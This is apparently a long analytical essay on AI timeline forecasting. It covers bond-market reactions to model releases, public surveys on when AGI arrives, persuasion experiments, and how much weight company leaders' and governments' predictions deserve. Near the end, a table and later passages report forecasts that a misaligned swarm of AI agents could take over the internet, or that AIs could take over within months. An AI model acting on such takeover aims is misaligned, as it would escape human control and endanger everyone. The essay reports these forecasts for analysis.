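The same study helps to judge the safer-debt theory. Christensen and Rudebusch used four models to estimate the *neutral rate*, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, excluding the term premium. Their estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around the releases. The matching far-ahead yield on inflation-protected bonds fell by about 0.63 points, so lower expected rates account for between a third and just over half of that fall. Kung and colleagues' theory mostly concerns the rest. The investment firm PIMCO, using one of the same four models, attributed about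 half of the fall in long yields to the term premium. Safer debt could therefore explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

The finding that yields fell around closed releases now seems fairly well supported, since it appears in windows of three days, six weeks and twelve weeks. These studies aren't independent, though, because they use mostly the same releases and bonds. Releases also weren't the only dates around which yields fell despite an overall rise. Christensen and Rudebusch found that ten-year yields fell in the three days around Federal Reserve meetings, by about 1.35 points in total since 2020.

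A pattern this regular should also attract traders. A ten-year bond that pays everything at the end gains about 1 percent when its yield falls by 0.1 percentage points. Anyone who had noticed the pattern could have bought such bonds before each release, and enough buyers would have made the pattern disappear. It may have lasted because release dates are hard to know in advance. Seven of the 30 releases came after Andrews and Farboodi first published their result in July 2025. Their estimates for good-news releases in 2025 have the same sign as those for earlier years.

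If the pattern is real, investors were repeatedly surprised in the same direction. That suggests they under-reacted, but we know only which way yields moved, not why. Yields would move the same way whether investors were slowly learning that AI will make most people poorer or that it will rescue the government's finances. Christensen and Rudebusch looked for support for the leading explanations in saving rates and surveys of inflation forecasters and found none.

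### Releases in 2026

No published test seems to be designed around the 2026 releases. The closest is PIMCO's from July 2026, which covers 43 release days since January 2023, possibly including some in 2026, for DeepSeek and four other companies. A real interest rate for the distant future fell by a total of about 1 percentage point on those days, although it rose by about 1 point over the whole period. PIMCO didn't compare the release days with randomly chosen days.

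A proper test for 2026 will be harder because bond markets were volatile for other reasons. PIMCO reports that ten-year yields rose by about half a percentage point between late February and late May, mostly because investors came to expect higher short-term rates.

AI companies have also started to affect yields directly, by borrowing. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt by early June, and analysts partly blamed AI investment for the highest 30-year yields since 2007. In *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), MSCI doubts that the effect is large, because investors increasingly treat these companies' bonds as ordinary corporate debt rather than substitutes for Treasuries. Still, a strong new model could now raise yields by encouraging more borrowing, even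 if its effect on growth forecasts lowered them.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a cleaner test than most releases in one respect, because Metaculus users had been forecasting its date and researchers can use those forecasts to measure how surprising it was. But it is a single event, and a move of a tenth of a point in the days around it could easily have another cause.

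## What does the public expect, and do new forecasts change its mind?

Survey results on when the public expects AI to match humans range from within a few years to never. In several US surveys since 2018, the public gave much earlier dates than AI researchers did, while in Sweden 72 percent of people said in 2024 that AI would never do every job as well as humans. Most people have never had a reason to settle on a date, and unlike bond investors or Metaculus users, they lose nothing by getting it wrong.

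### The dates people give

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, asked 2,000 US adults in 2018 how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was to be developed within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54, 70 and 88 percent. They combined the answers in the same way as the 2016 survey of AI researchers and got a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

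The two groups were forecasting different things. The public's HLMI had to beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks, while the researchers' had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the 35-year gap, partly because the gap was so big. That argument looks weaker now that a change of wording has moved researchers' own dates by 69 years. They also pointed to a 2017 pilot survey with similarly early answers, but its question was about computers with the intelligence of "an average human being", which isn't the researchers' milestone either. A study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which they cite, is better evidence. The median forecast was 2061 among its AI experts and 2039 among its non-experts, who were readers of a news article about AI. The public's dates were probably earlier than the experts',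 but by less than 35 years.

Later surveys used other milestones. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reported on AIMS, a US survey series that added questions about AGI in 2023. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reported a survey of a random sample of Swedes, a quarter of whom replied. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presented a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development.

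| Survey | Who answered | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2,000 US adults, 2018 | Machines beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks | Even odds by 2026 |
| Anthis and colleagues | 1,099 US adults, mid-2023 | AGI, with no definition | Median of 2 years |
| Anthis and colleagues | The same people | Human-level AI and superintelligence, with no definitions | Median of 5 years for each |
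| Fors Connolly and colleagues | 1,026 people in Sweden, June–October 2024 | AI does all types of jobs as well as humans | 72% never, 13% within 10 years |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | Expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks | 49% within 2 years |
| Future of Life Institute | The same people | Superhuman AI, which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 49% within 5 years |

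The 2023 medians leave out people who answered "never", but this doesn't explain the difference from Sweden. Among Swedes who did expect AI to do every job, the median answer was 11 to 15 years.

The form of the Swedish question probably matters more. Respondents first chose between "will" and "will not", and only those who chose "will" gave a date. The question was also about jobs, and AI researchers give later dates when asked about jobs. Fors Connolly and colleagues say this wording may have made their respondents more sceptical too.

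The US poll of 2025 probably pushed people the other way. Before asking for dates, the polling firm showed people a description of each kind of AI, reproduced in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm named four large companies working on expert-level AI and told people that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. Few respondents accepted that, since they put superhuman AI years after expert-level AI, but they had still read that serious people expected it soon.

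### Beliefs or guesses?

Some of these answers don't fit together. In the 2023 survey, people expected superintelligence at the same time as human-level AI, and AGI three years earlier, although specialists use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing. Perhaps many people took "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI in general, which they could already see. In Sweden, 34 percent expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28 percent expected AI to do all jobs as well as people. Both answers can be true, since a machine might escape human control without being able to do every job, but people seem to have reacted to each phrase separately.

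Anthis and colleagues also asked about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, in a separate 2023 survey of 1,169 people. When the question asked how many years away it was, 10 percent said it would never happen. When it asked whether AI could *ever* be sentient and allowed "not sure" as an answer, 24 percent said never and 38 percent were not sure. Many of the people who had given a number of years, or said that sentient AI already existed, therefore had no firm view. The same may be true of some answers to the question about AGI, which used the same format, though sentience is a harder subject than ability.

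The clearest mismatch is between two US polls taken six months apart. In autumn 2025, half of Americans expected superhuman AI within five years, after reading a description of it that included the planning needed to run a large business. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to compare AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, now and in ten years. Only 14 percent thought AI would run a business better than people in ten years, and another 22 percent weren't sure. For scientific research, 28 percent expected AI to be better in ten years, barely more than the 26 percent who thought it already was. Expectations rose more for diagnosing illness (from 22 to 31 percent) and driving (from 14 to 22 percent).

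The two polls' different samples and questions can't plausibly explain the gap between 49 and 14 percent. People seem to predict an early date when a poll asks about "superhuman AI" but expect slow progress when it asks about work they can picture.

Answers also depend on whether people have a number to start from. The record for AI's time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long that horizon would be by the end of 2026. The public's median was 3 hours, close to the experts'. But the public expected slower progress than the experts toward an 8-hour horizon, unlike on the 2018 question, and its date was seven years later than theirs.

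Few people know much about how AI works. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues offered people in the US, Germany and Italy a reward for correctly identifying how systems such as ChatGPT operate (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). About 24 percent chose the right answer, that they use prediction techniques, from three options. Random guessing would have scored 33 percent.

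The public still seems to have some real beliefs about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,241 US adults twice in 2026, about four months apart. Their answers about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years had a correlation of 0.64 between the two interviews. If nobody's true opinion changed, about 64 percent of the variation in answers came from lasting differences between people, and the rest from noise. If people had made up their answers on the spot each time, the correlation would have been near zero.

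People's views about jobs also seem real, and they have changed a lot. In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over the same period, the share of employed people worried that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 percent. The share of people who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI hardly changed, going from 47 to 45 percent in the poll's trend data.

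Fifty-one percent of Americans also said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8 percent said slower. This is odd if people had really expected AGI by 2025. It makes more sense if the short dates were guesses and people judged the pace of AI by what they saw in their own lives.

### Telling people a date

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, a co-author of the 2018 survey, tested whether a forecast changes people's minds. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to take over many kinds of work, including programming, legal support, teaching and nursing. Each of these groups saw a different year for this (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group got no timeline.

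Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's. They rated their confidence in those estimates, their worry about losing work, and their support for policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

The year made almost no difference. As the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) puts it, shorter timelines generally "did not increase concerns about job loss" or support for those policies. The estimated dates for automation barely moved. Only the 2060 message significantly raised worry about job loss. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three messages, reading any of them raised concern about unemployment caused by technology, but did not change what people wanted the government to do. (A university news article, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), opens by saying that shorter timelines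 made people slightly more anxious, which doesn't match the abstract.)

The result was surprising because, according to *construal level theory* in psychology, a threat feels more concrete when it is closer in time. A warning about 2026 should therefore have alarmed people more than one about 2060. Menon and Zhang concluded that beliefs about automation are "stubborn", and suggested that people may have found 2060 more credible than claims of imminent disruption.

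The second idea conflicts with the polls. If Americans really expected AGI in two years and human-level AI in five, as they said in 2023, then forecasts of 2026 and 2030 should have seemed about right and 2060 far too late. Either the dates in the polls weren't firm beliefs, or people expected powerful AI soon without expecting it to take many jobs, or credibility isn't the explanation. We can't tell which from the experiment, because Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

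The 2060 result may also be due to chance. With three messages and a 5 percent threshold, the chance that at least one would appear significant by accident is roughly 14 percent, and the survey measured several outcomes, which raises that chance. Finding a significant effect for the 2060 message but not for the 2026 message doesn't prove that their effects differed.

The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, two groups of that size must differ by almost 6 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that naming an early year doesn't change opinion much, but only weak evidence that it has no effect.

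A bigger gap in the design is that Menon and Zhang interviewed each person only once, after the reading, so they can't tell how surprising each message was to its reader. Someone who already thought AI would take jobs by 2030 had no reason to change their answer after reading the 2030 message, and looks the same in the results as someone who ignored it. Menon and Zhang can compare group averages but can't see whether any individual changed their answer.

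Other kinds of messages do change opinion. Battiston and colleagues gave each of 11,418 people either no text or one of three fictional political statements about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement that promised to protect workers raised the share who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These effects showed up partly because the groups were almost five times as large as Menon and Zhang's. The statements also told people what would happen and what a politician would do about it, while Menon and Zhang changed only the year, which may be a poor way to persuade people.

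### Experts, and an audience at Harvard

Short readings hardly changed experts' views either, even though experts already know the terminology. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI specialists and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after a reading that took less than five minutes. The readings were an essay excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a well-known warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news article as a baseline.

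Concern about AI risk rose slightly after the readings, but the increase could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only large effects. The survey also had no question about when AGI would arrive.

The written comments are more informative than the averages because they show that some respondents had read the argument and rejected it, not ignored it. One complained that a text's authors "extrapolate naively from a graph", and another compared its reasoning to old predictions that computers would match the brain once they had enough transistors. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews, in which AI is either a tool people can control or an agent they can't, and that a few pages of contrary evidence don't easily change those views.

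Attending an hour-long talk seems to change people's minds more. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at Harvard that advanced AI could kill everyone, then answered a moderator's counterarguments and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that the same 89 attendees gave before and after the event, when they chose one of seven ranges for the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

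Afterwards, 33 percent of respondents chose a higher range, 7 percent a lower one, and 61 percent the same one. The average estimate rose from about 50 to 57 percent. The 15 people who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most, with nine raising them and none lowering them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

This is how people should behave if they learn from evidence, because a newcomer learns more from the same talk. Social pressure would produce the same pattern if newcomers are more inclined to give the answer a speaker has just spent an hour defending. Without a control group, such as people who filled in both surveys around a talk on another subject, we can't tell the two explanations apart. The audience had also chosen to come, and its starting estimate was ten times the 5 percent median among AI researchers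 in 2023. The study's two authors were the speaker and the moderator.

The Harvard result is compatible with Menon and Zhang's. The Harvard audience changed its estimate of the probability of a disaster, which people can do without changing their view of when AGI will arrive, and nobody followed up to see whether the change lasted.

### How much attention voters pay

People can hold a belief but rarely think about it. In a late 2024 survey by Battiston and colleagues, 64 percent of respondents who weren't shown a political statement wanted politicians to act on AI and automation, but parties' platforms and social media posts barely mentioned the subject. The researchers also offered all participants a choice of real Change.org petitions. Almost 43 percent said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did.

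A forecast that AI will arrive sooner has little effect on people who agree that AI matters but won't follow a link about it. At the end of 2025, hardly any Americans named technology as the country's top problem. Still, people normally do less than they intend to, and if 3 percent of a country signed a petition, that would be a lot of signatures.

Battiston and colleagues also found that the optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, and that the statements tended to bring opposing sides closer together. People who already liked the technology responded more to the pessimistic text, and people who disliked it responded more to the optimistic one. This gives politicians a reason to avoid the subject, since a party would gain little by using it to mobilize its own supporters.

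By 2026, data centres had become a much more pressing issue for voters. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent between the spring and the summer. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, which is within the margin of error. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI also stayed about the same, at 78 and then 76 percent.

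Attitudes to local data centres shifted by 12 points while beliefs about AI's future hardly moved. In the Quinnipiac poll, opponents of a local data centre mostly cited electricity costs (72 percent) and water use (64 percent). The poll offered only one other reason, noise, so these answers can't show whether fear of powerful AI played a part, but people didn't need a forecast about AGI to change their minds.

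Most people also don't seem to expect AI to affect their own lives much. In the YouGov poll, 61 percent thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19 percent thought the same about their own life. Someone who expects a large effect on society but not on their own life can accept an alarming forecast and still see no reason to act on it.

### Anchored, inattentive or unpersuaded?

Most people don't seem to have a date in mind for when AI will reach a given level of ability, so "anchored" is the wrong word for the public's expectations. Their answers change by decades with the wording, and half the country can expect superhuman AI within five years while few people expect AI to run a business well within ten. "Inattentive" fits better, but only for dates. People have noticed AI, worry about jobs more than they did a year earlier, and object to data centres nearby.

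Some people probably doubt new forecasts, as the experts who objected to the graph did. Doubt would also be a natural response to hearing in 2024 that AI could replace teachers and nurses by 2026, but nobody has measured how many of Menon and Zhang's respondents were doubtful.

None of the surveys in the table above asked the same people for a date twice, and doing so would be the cheapest way to learn more. Researchers could ask people for a date and how sure they are of it, ask again a few weeks later, and then show a random half of them an expert forecast. Afterwards they could ask whether people found the forecast believable and, later still, whether they remembered it. The three explanations predict different results:

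| If people are | Their date when asked again, with no news | The forecast | Their date after the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored | About the same | They remember it and find it believable | About the same |
| Inattentive | Often very different | Most forget it | Changes, but hardly more than without the forecast |
| Unpersuaded | About the same | They remember it and don't believe it | About the same |

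Asking for a date at the start would also identify people whose expectations already matched the forecast. Leaving weeks between interviews would help because people who have just written down a year will tend to stay near it.

The Annenberg panel could be used for most of this, since 93 percent of its spring respondents answered again in the summer. A correlation of around 0.6 between the first and second dates people give would mean that their dates are about as stable as their views of AI's impact. If the correlation were near zero, a poll finding that Americans expect AGI in two years would be almost no evidence of what they believe.

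## How much weight do predictions by AI companies and governments carry?

Leaders of AI companies probably deserve more weight than most forecasters on what AI will do in the next year, because they see results before anyone else. There is much less reason to think they know more than other forecasters about the 2030s. The best-known prediction by a government official, a 2025 remark by the president of the European Commission, seems to have rested mostly on what company leaders had said. Company leaders also partly control the pace they predict, so listeners have to judge whether a statement is a forecast or a promise.

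### Forecasts and promises

Central bankers have the same problem. With its interest rate already near zero after the 2008 financial crisis, the Fed tried to help the economy by talking about future rates. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) separated two kinds of announcement. *Delphic* guidance only forecasts what the bank will do, while *Odyssean* guidance, named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast, publicly commits the bank to a future action.

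The same words can mean opposite things depending on whether they are a forecast or a promise. If the Fed says rates will stay low because it expects a weak economy, that is bad news, but a promise to keep them low even after the economy recovers is a reason to spend now. The promise is hard to keep because, as Campbell and colleagues explained in a draft of the paper, it departs from the rule that describes the bank's own preferences, and the bank will want to return to that rule when the time comes.

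AI companies make both forecasts, such as a chief executive saying that AI will match people by 2030, and commitments, such as a company saying it will delay a training run. Much of what they say falls in between. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). A reporter at The Information described the same two dates as a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist.

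A goal like this implies a forecast, since a company is unlikely to announce something it thinks impossible. It also helps to bring the result about, because the company assigns staff and computers to it. But it isn't an Odyssean commitment, because OpenAI wants to build an automated researcher anyway and so has no temptation to go back on its word. A promise to go slower than competitors is closer to an Odyssean commitment.

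### What company leaders predicted

These are some of the predictions that have a date and a result that someone could in principle check:

| Said | By | Prediction | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code in 3 to 6 months, and perhaps essentially all of it in 12 | September 2025, March 2026 | Too early for software in general |
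| By April 2025 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | AGI within five years | 2030 | Open |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | An automated AI research intern (a goal) | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | A true automated AI researcher (a goal) | March 2028 | Open |
| January 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI may be only 1 to 2 years from building its next generation by itself | January 2027 to January 2028 | Open |
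| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A misaligned swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months | March to September 2027 | Open |

The target dates of only two of the six predictions have passed. Amodei made the prediction about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and didn't say whose code it covered. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI models had come to write "most of the code at major AI companies". Those companies adopted the tools first, so if the prediction covered all software, September 2025 was almost certainly too early. The direction was right, and people who dismissed the prediction altogether were further off.

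OpenAI's claim about the intern is harder to judge, because the company set the goal, defined it and measured the result. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines a "research intern" as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every day of their own. However, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

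The figures are compatible with the claim, since an intern needs steering too. They are less encouraging for March 2028, because high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output and people still chose which ideas to pursue, a large part of a full researcher's job.

The January prediction comes from Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the day before Kahn (2026) reviewed it in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. The prediction about the internet comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and concerns what such a swarm *could* do. Nobody will find out whether it was right unless a disaster happens, although tests in isolated networks could give a hint.

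The table's only prediction from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is the shared one about AGI. The table also leaves out most of what these people say, because a phrase like "a few years away" can't be scored.

### Do their dates stay the same distance away?

A common complaint is that company leaders always put AGI a year or two ahead. No-news drift gives a way to test this.

OpenAI's target date of March 2028 for the full researcher hasn't slipped, so the complaint is wrong about this date. The target was 29 months away when Altman announced it and about 18 months away when OpenAI repeated it in September 2026. If it had been a median forecast that assumed a constant yearly chance of success, it should have moved to around January 2029. But the unchanged date isn't much evidence of good forecasting, because companies are reluctant to move a public deadline before they have to.

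Amodei's statements about "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, fit the complaint better. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that it could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 Amodei said it could be as little as one to two years away, so no earlier than January 2027. In those fifteen months, the earliest date moved later by between one and thirteen months, depending on which part of 2026 Amodei had in mind.

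Drift doesn't explain this slip. A forecast of "as early as 2026" gives 2025 almost no chance, so a 2025 without powerful AI shouldn't have changed it. Amodei must have become somewhat less optimistic, which is a normal revision. Several other forecasters did the same that year, when measured progress fell short of the fastest scenarios. Amodei also said both times that powerful AI could take much longer, which listeners tend to forget.

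Two statements are too few to establish a habit. If a leader's true median was 18 months away the whole time, there would still be a one in four chance of three years passing without the event.

### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

All three of these leaders had predicted AGI by 2030, while the median expert on the LEAP panel said 2050. LEAP's demanding definition explains some of the gap, but differences in wording would need to have an unusually large effect to explain all of it.

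The case for giving weight to the leaders' predictions is that they know things the panel doesn't. They see models months before the public, know how much computing power they have ordered, and decide how to use it. No outsider could have collected OpenAI's figures on its own researchers, for example. Even METR's report on Anthropic was redacted, so its readers knew less than Anthropic's managers.

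One argument against giving these predictions much weight is that AI companies profit when people believe them. More than 70 scientists who wrote to the European Commission in November 2025 called such predictions "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". There is also a selection effect, since people who think AGI is a lifetime away rarely start companies to build it.

AI company leaders might exaggerate out of commercial interest, but having that motive doesn't show that they did. The best check is their record, which was better than almost everyone else's in Todd's scorecard. It is reasonable to give their predictions less weight because of self-interest, but people who ignored them completely ended up further from the truth.

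Inside knowledge also helps mainly with near-term forecasts. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that any one company's private knowledge gives it a lead of only months. That helps a great deal in forecasting next year. But the disagreement with LEAP is mostly about whether today's methods will lead to AGI and how quickly AI will speed up its own development, and nobody has seen the answers in a laboratory yet.

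### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic made the kind of announcement Campbell and colleagues would call Odyssean. Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the decision; Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

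Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and described Anthropic's version as an experiment.

People who model AI progress have estimated how such measures would affect when very advanced AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimates. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran their own calculations with that group's model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, looked at a stronger measure.

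| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 37 days for superintelligence |
| A 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5–5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
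| A 15% cap on the computing power that goes to capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year, for an intelligence explosion |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. But six weeks is 42 days, so even doubling the estimate would mean a delay of less than a week. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can continue their research with the models they already have. Gould and Bostock likewise say that waiting periods have a modest effect because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

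OpenAI's experience suggests that this part of the modelling is realistic. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. The following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of what Astra had lost, so the total hardly changed. These figures cover only one week at one company, and they don't measure how useful the replacement work was.

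All the estimates in the table come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The model also assumes that AI will soon greatly speed up AI research. Someone who expects slower, steadier progress would probably think a late pretraining run matters more.

Reactions to the announcement depend heavily on what people wanted from it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait almost indescribably inadequate. On the optimistic assumption that AI needs six more generations of Claude once it starts improving itself, the six waits would total 84 days. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in so close a race. Both views can be right, because a delay can use up a good part of Anthropic's lead and still hardly change when somebody builds dangerous AI.

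The delay itself should therefore barely change a forecaster's date, but what it implies about future behaviour might justify a larger change. Most published dates assume no deliberate slowdown. If someone raised their probability of a slowdown that would set the whole field back a year from 10 to 20 percent after reading Amodei, their expected date would move about five weeks later, more than ten times the direct effect. There is no good way to tell whether 20 percent is right.

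Listeners could also hear the announcement as Delphic, just as a promise of low interest rates can sound like a forecast of a weak economy. If a company says its next model needs stronger safeguards, they may conclude that the model will be very capable and move their predicted dates earlier.

### "Already next year"

The most discussed government prediction comes from the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* on 20 May 2025. Von der Leyen (2025) said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and then added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

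Three months earlier, von der Leyen had been more careful in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris, saying that "some expect" such models within a year. In the later speech she gave nearly the same date, but said that "we" expected them.

Scientists asked what the claim was based on. On 10 November the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter from 73 of them asking von der Leyen to withdraw it (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, counted more than 200 signatures. According to the letter (reproduced in the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025), the Commission disclosed after a lengthy process that it had relied on statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head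 of the chip company Nvidia. The Commission's published reply neither confirmed nor disputed this account.

The scientists objected that these people had something to sell, and that by repeating their claims the Commission risked harmful policies and wasted public money. Shrishak and Birhane add that similar language had reached policy documents. In its AI Continent plan, the Commission expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence".

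A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Its point was that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planning should allow for different scenarios.

That is a much weaker claim than the one in the speech, and the Commission could have cited a better source for it. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers had moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 13 years earlier, which would have supported the reply but not the speech's "next year".

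The scientists also called the statement inaccurate, but at the end of 2026 von der Leyen's sentence looks closer to the truth than their letter does, even if her sourcing was poor. AI has since solved two Millennium Prize problems: Navier–Stokes, as Daily Baltic reported, and the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof independent mathematicians confirmed the next day, according to Williams. These results are hard to describe as nowhere near human reasoning. Models still do poorly on some work that needs judgement, though, and "approach" is too vague to score.

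The sourcing still matters when weighing the evidence. Someone who hears a prediction from Altman, Amodei and the president of the Commission may think that a more neutral party agrees with the two CEOs. If the letter is right, the president's statement adds no information to theirs.

### Bodies that publish measurements

Some official bodies publish evidence rather than predicted dates. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by around 30 governments, summarizes research on what AI can do and describes several possible paths for progress, from slow to extremely fast. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs its own tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

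These publications are less exposed to commercial interest, and other people can check a doubling time within a year or two. But readers have to turn the evidence into a date themselves, and forecasters who agree on a doubling time can still predict dates many years apart. A minister preparing a budget speech can use a sentence from Altman more easily than a set of scenarios from Bengio.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR could estimate how fast Anthropic is progressing only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided what readers could see. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. This should help, but the access is voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw it.

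### Did any of these statements change what people believe?

There is evidence that central banks' promises work, at least sometimes. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the Fed's guidance did worse in the first years after the crisis than following its usual rule would have. From late 2011, once the Fed began attaching calendar dates to its statements, Odyssean guidance (public commitments about future policy) seems to have raised economic activity and moved inflation closer to target.

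The evidence that these predictions influence expectations about AI is mostly anecdotal. If the letter's account is right, company leaders' statements shaped what the head of the European Commission told an audience of budget officials. Some LEAP panelists cited the head of Google DeepMind when explaining a forecast. The public seems much harder to influence, since naming an earlier year in Menon and Zhang's experiment had almost no effect.

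In autumn 2026, a company leader's claim about AI progress could be roughly compared with a measurement. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The AI Futures Project did not publish its move to 2027 until November, and Lifland and colleagues attributed the move to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI, which is consistent with Amodei's unquantified claim that AI was the main cause.

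Other people also changed their forecasts after the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Futures Project publishes only every few months and may have changed its forecast slightly in September without saying so. Still, forecasters who follow the subject closely cited an outside evaluator's number as their reason, and it came with a range they could put into a model.

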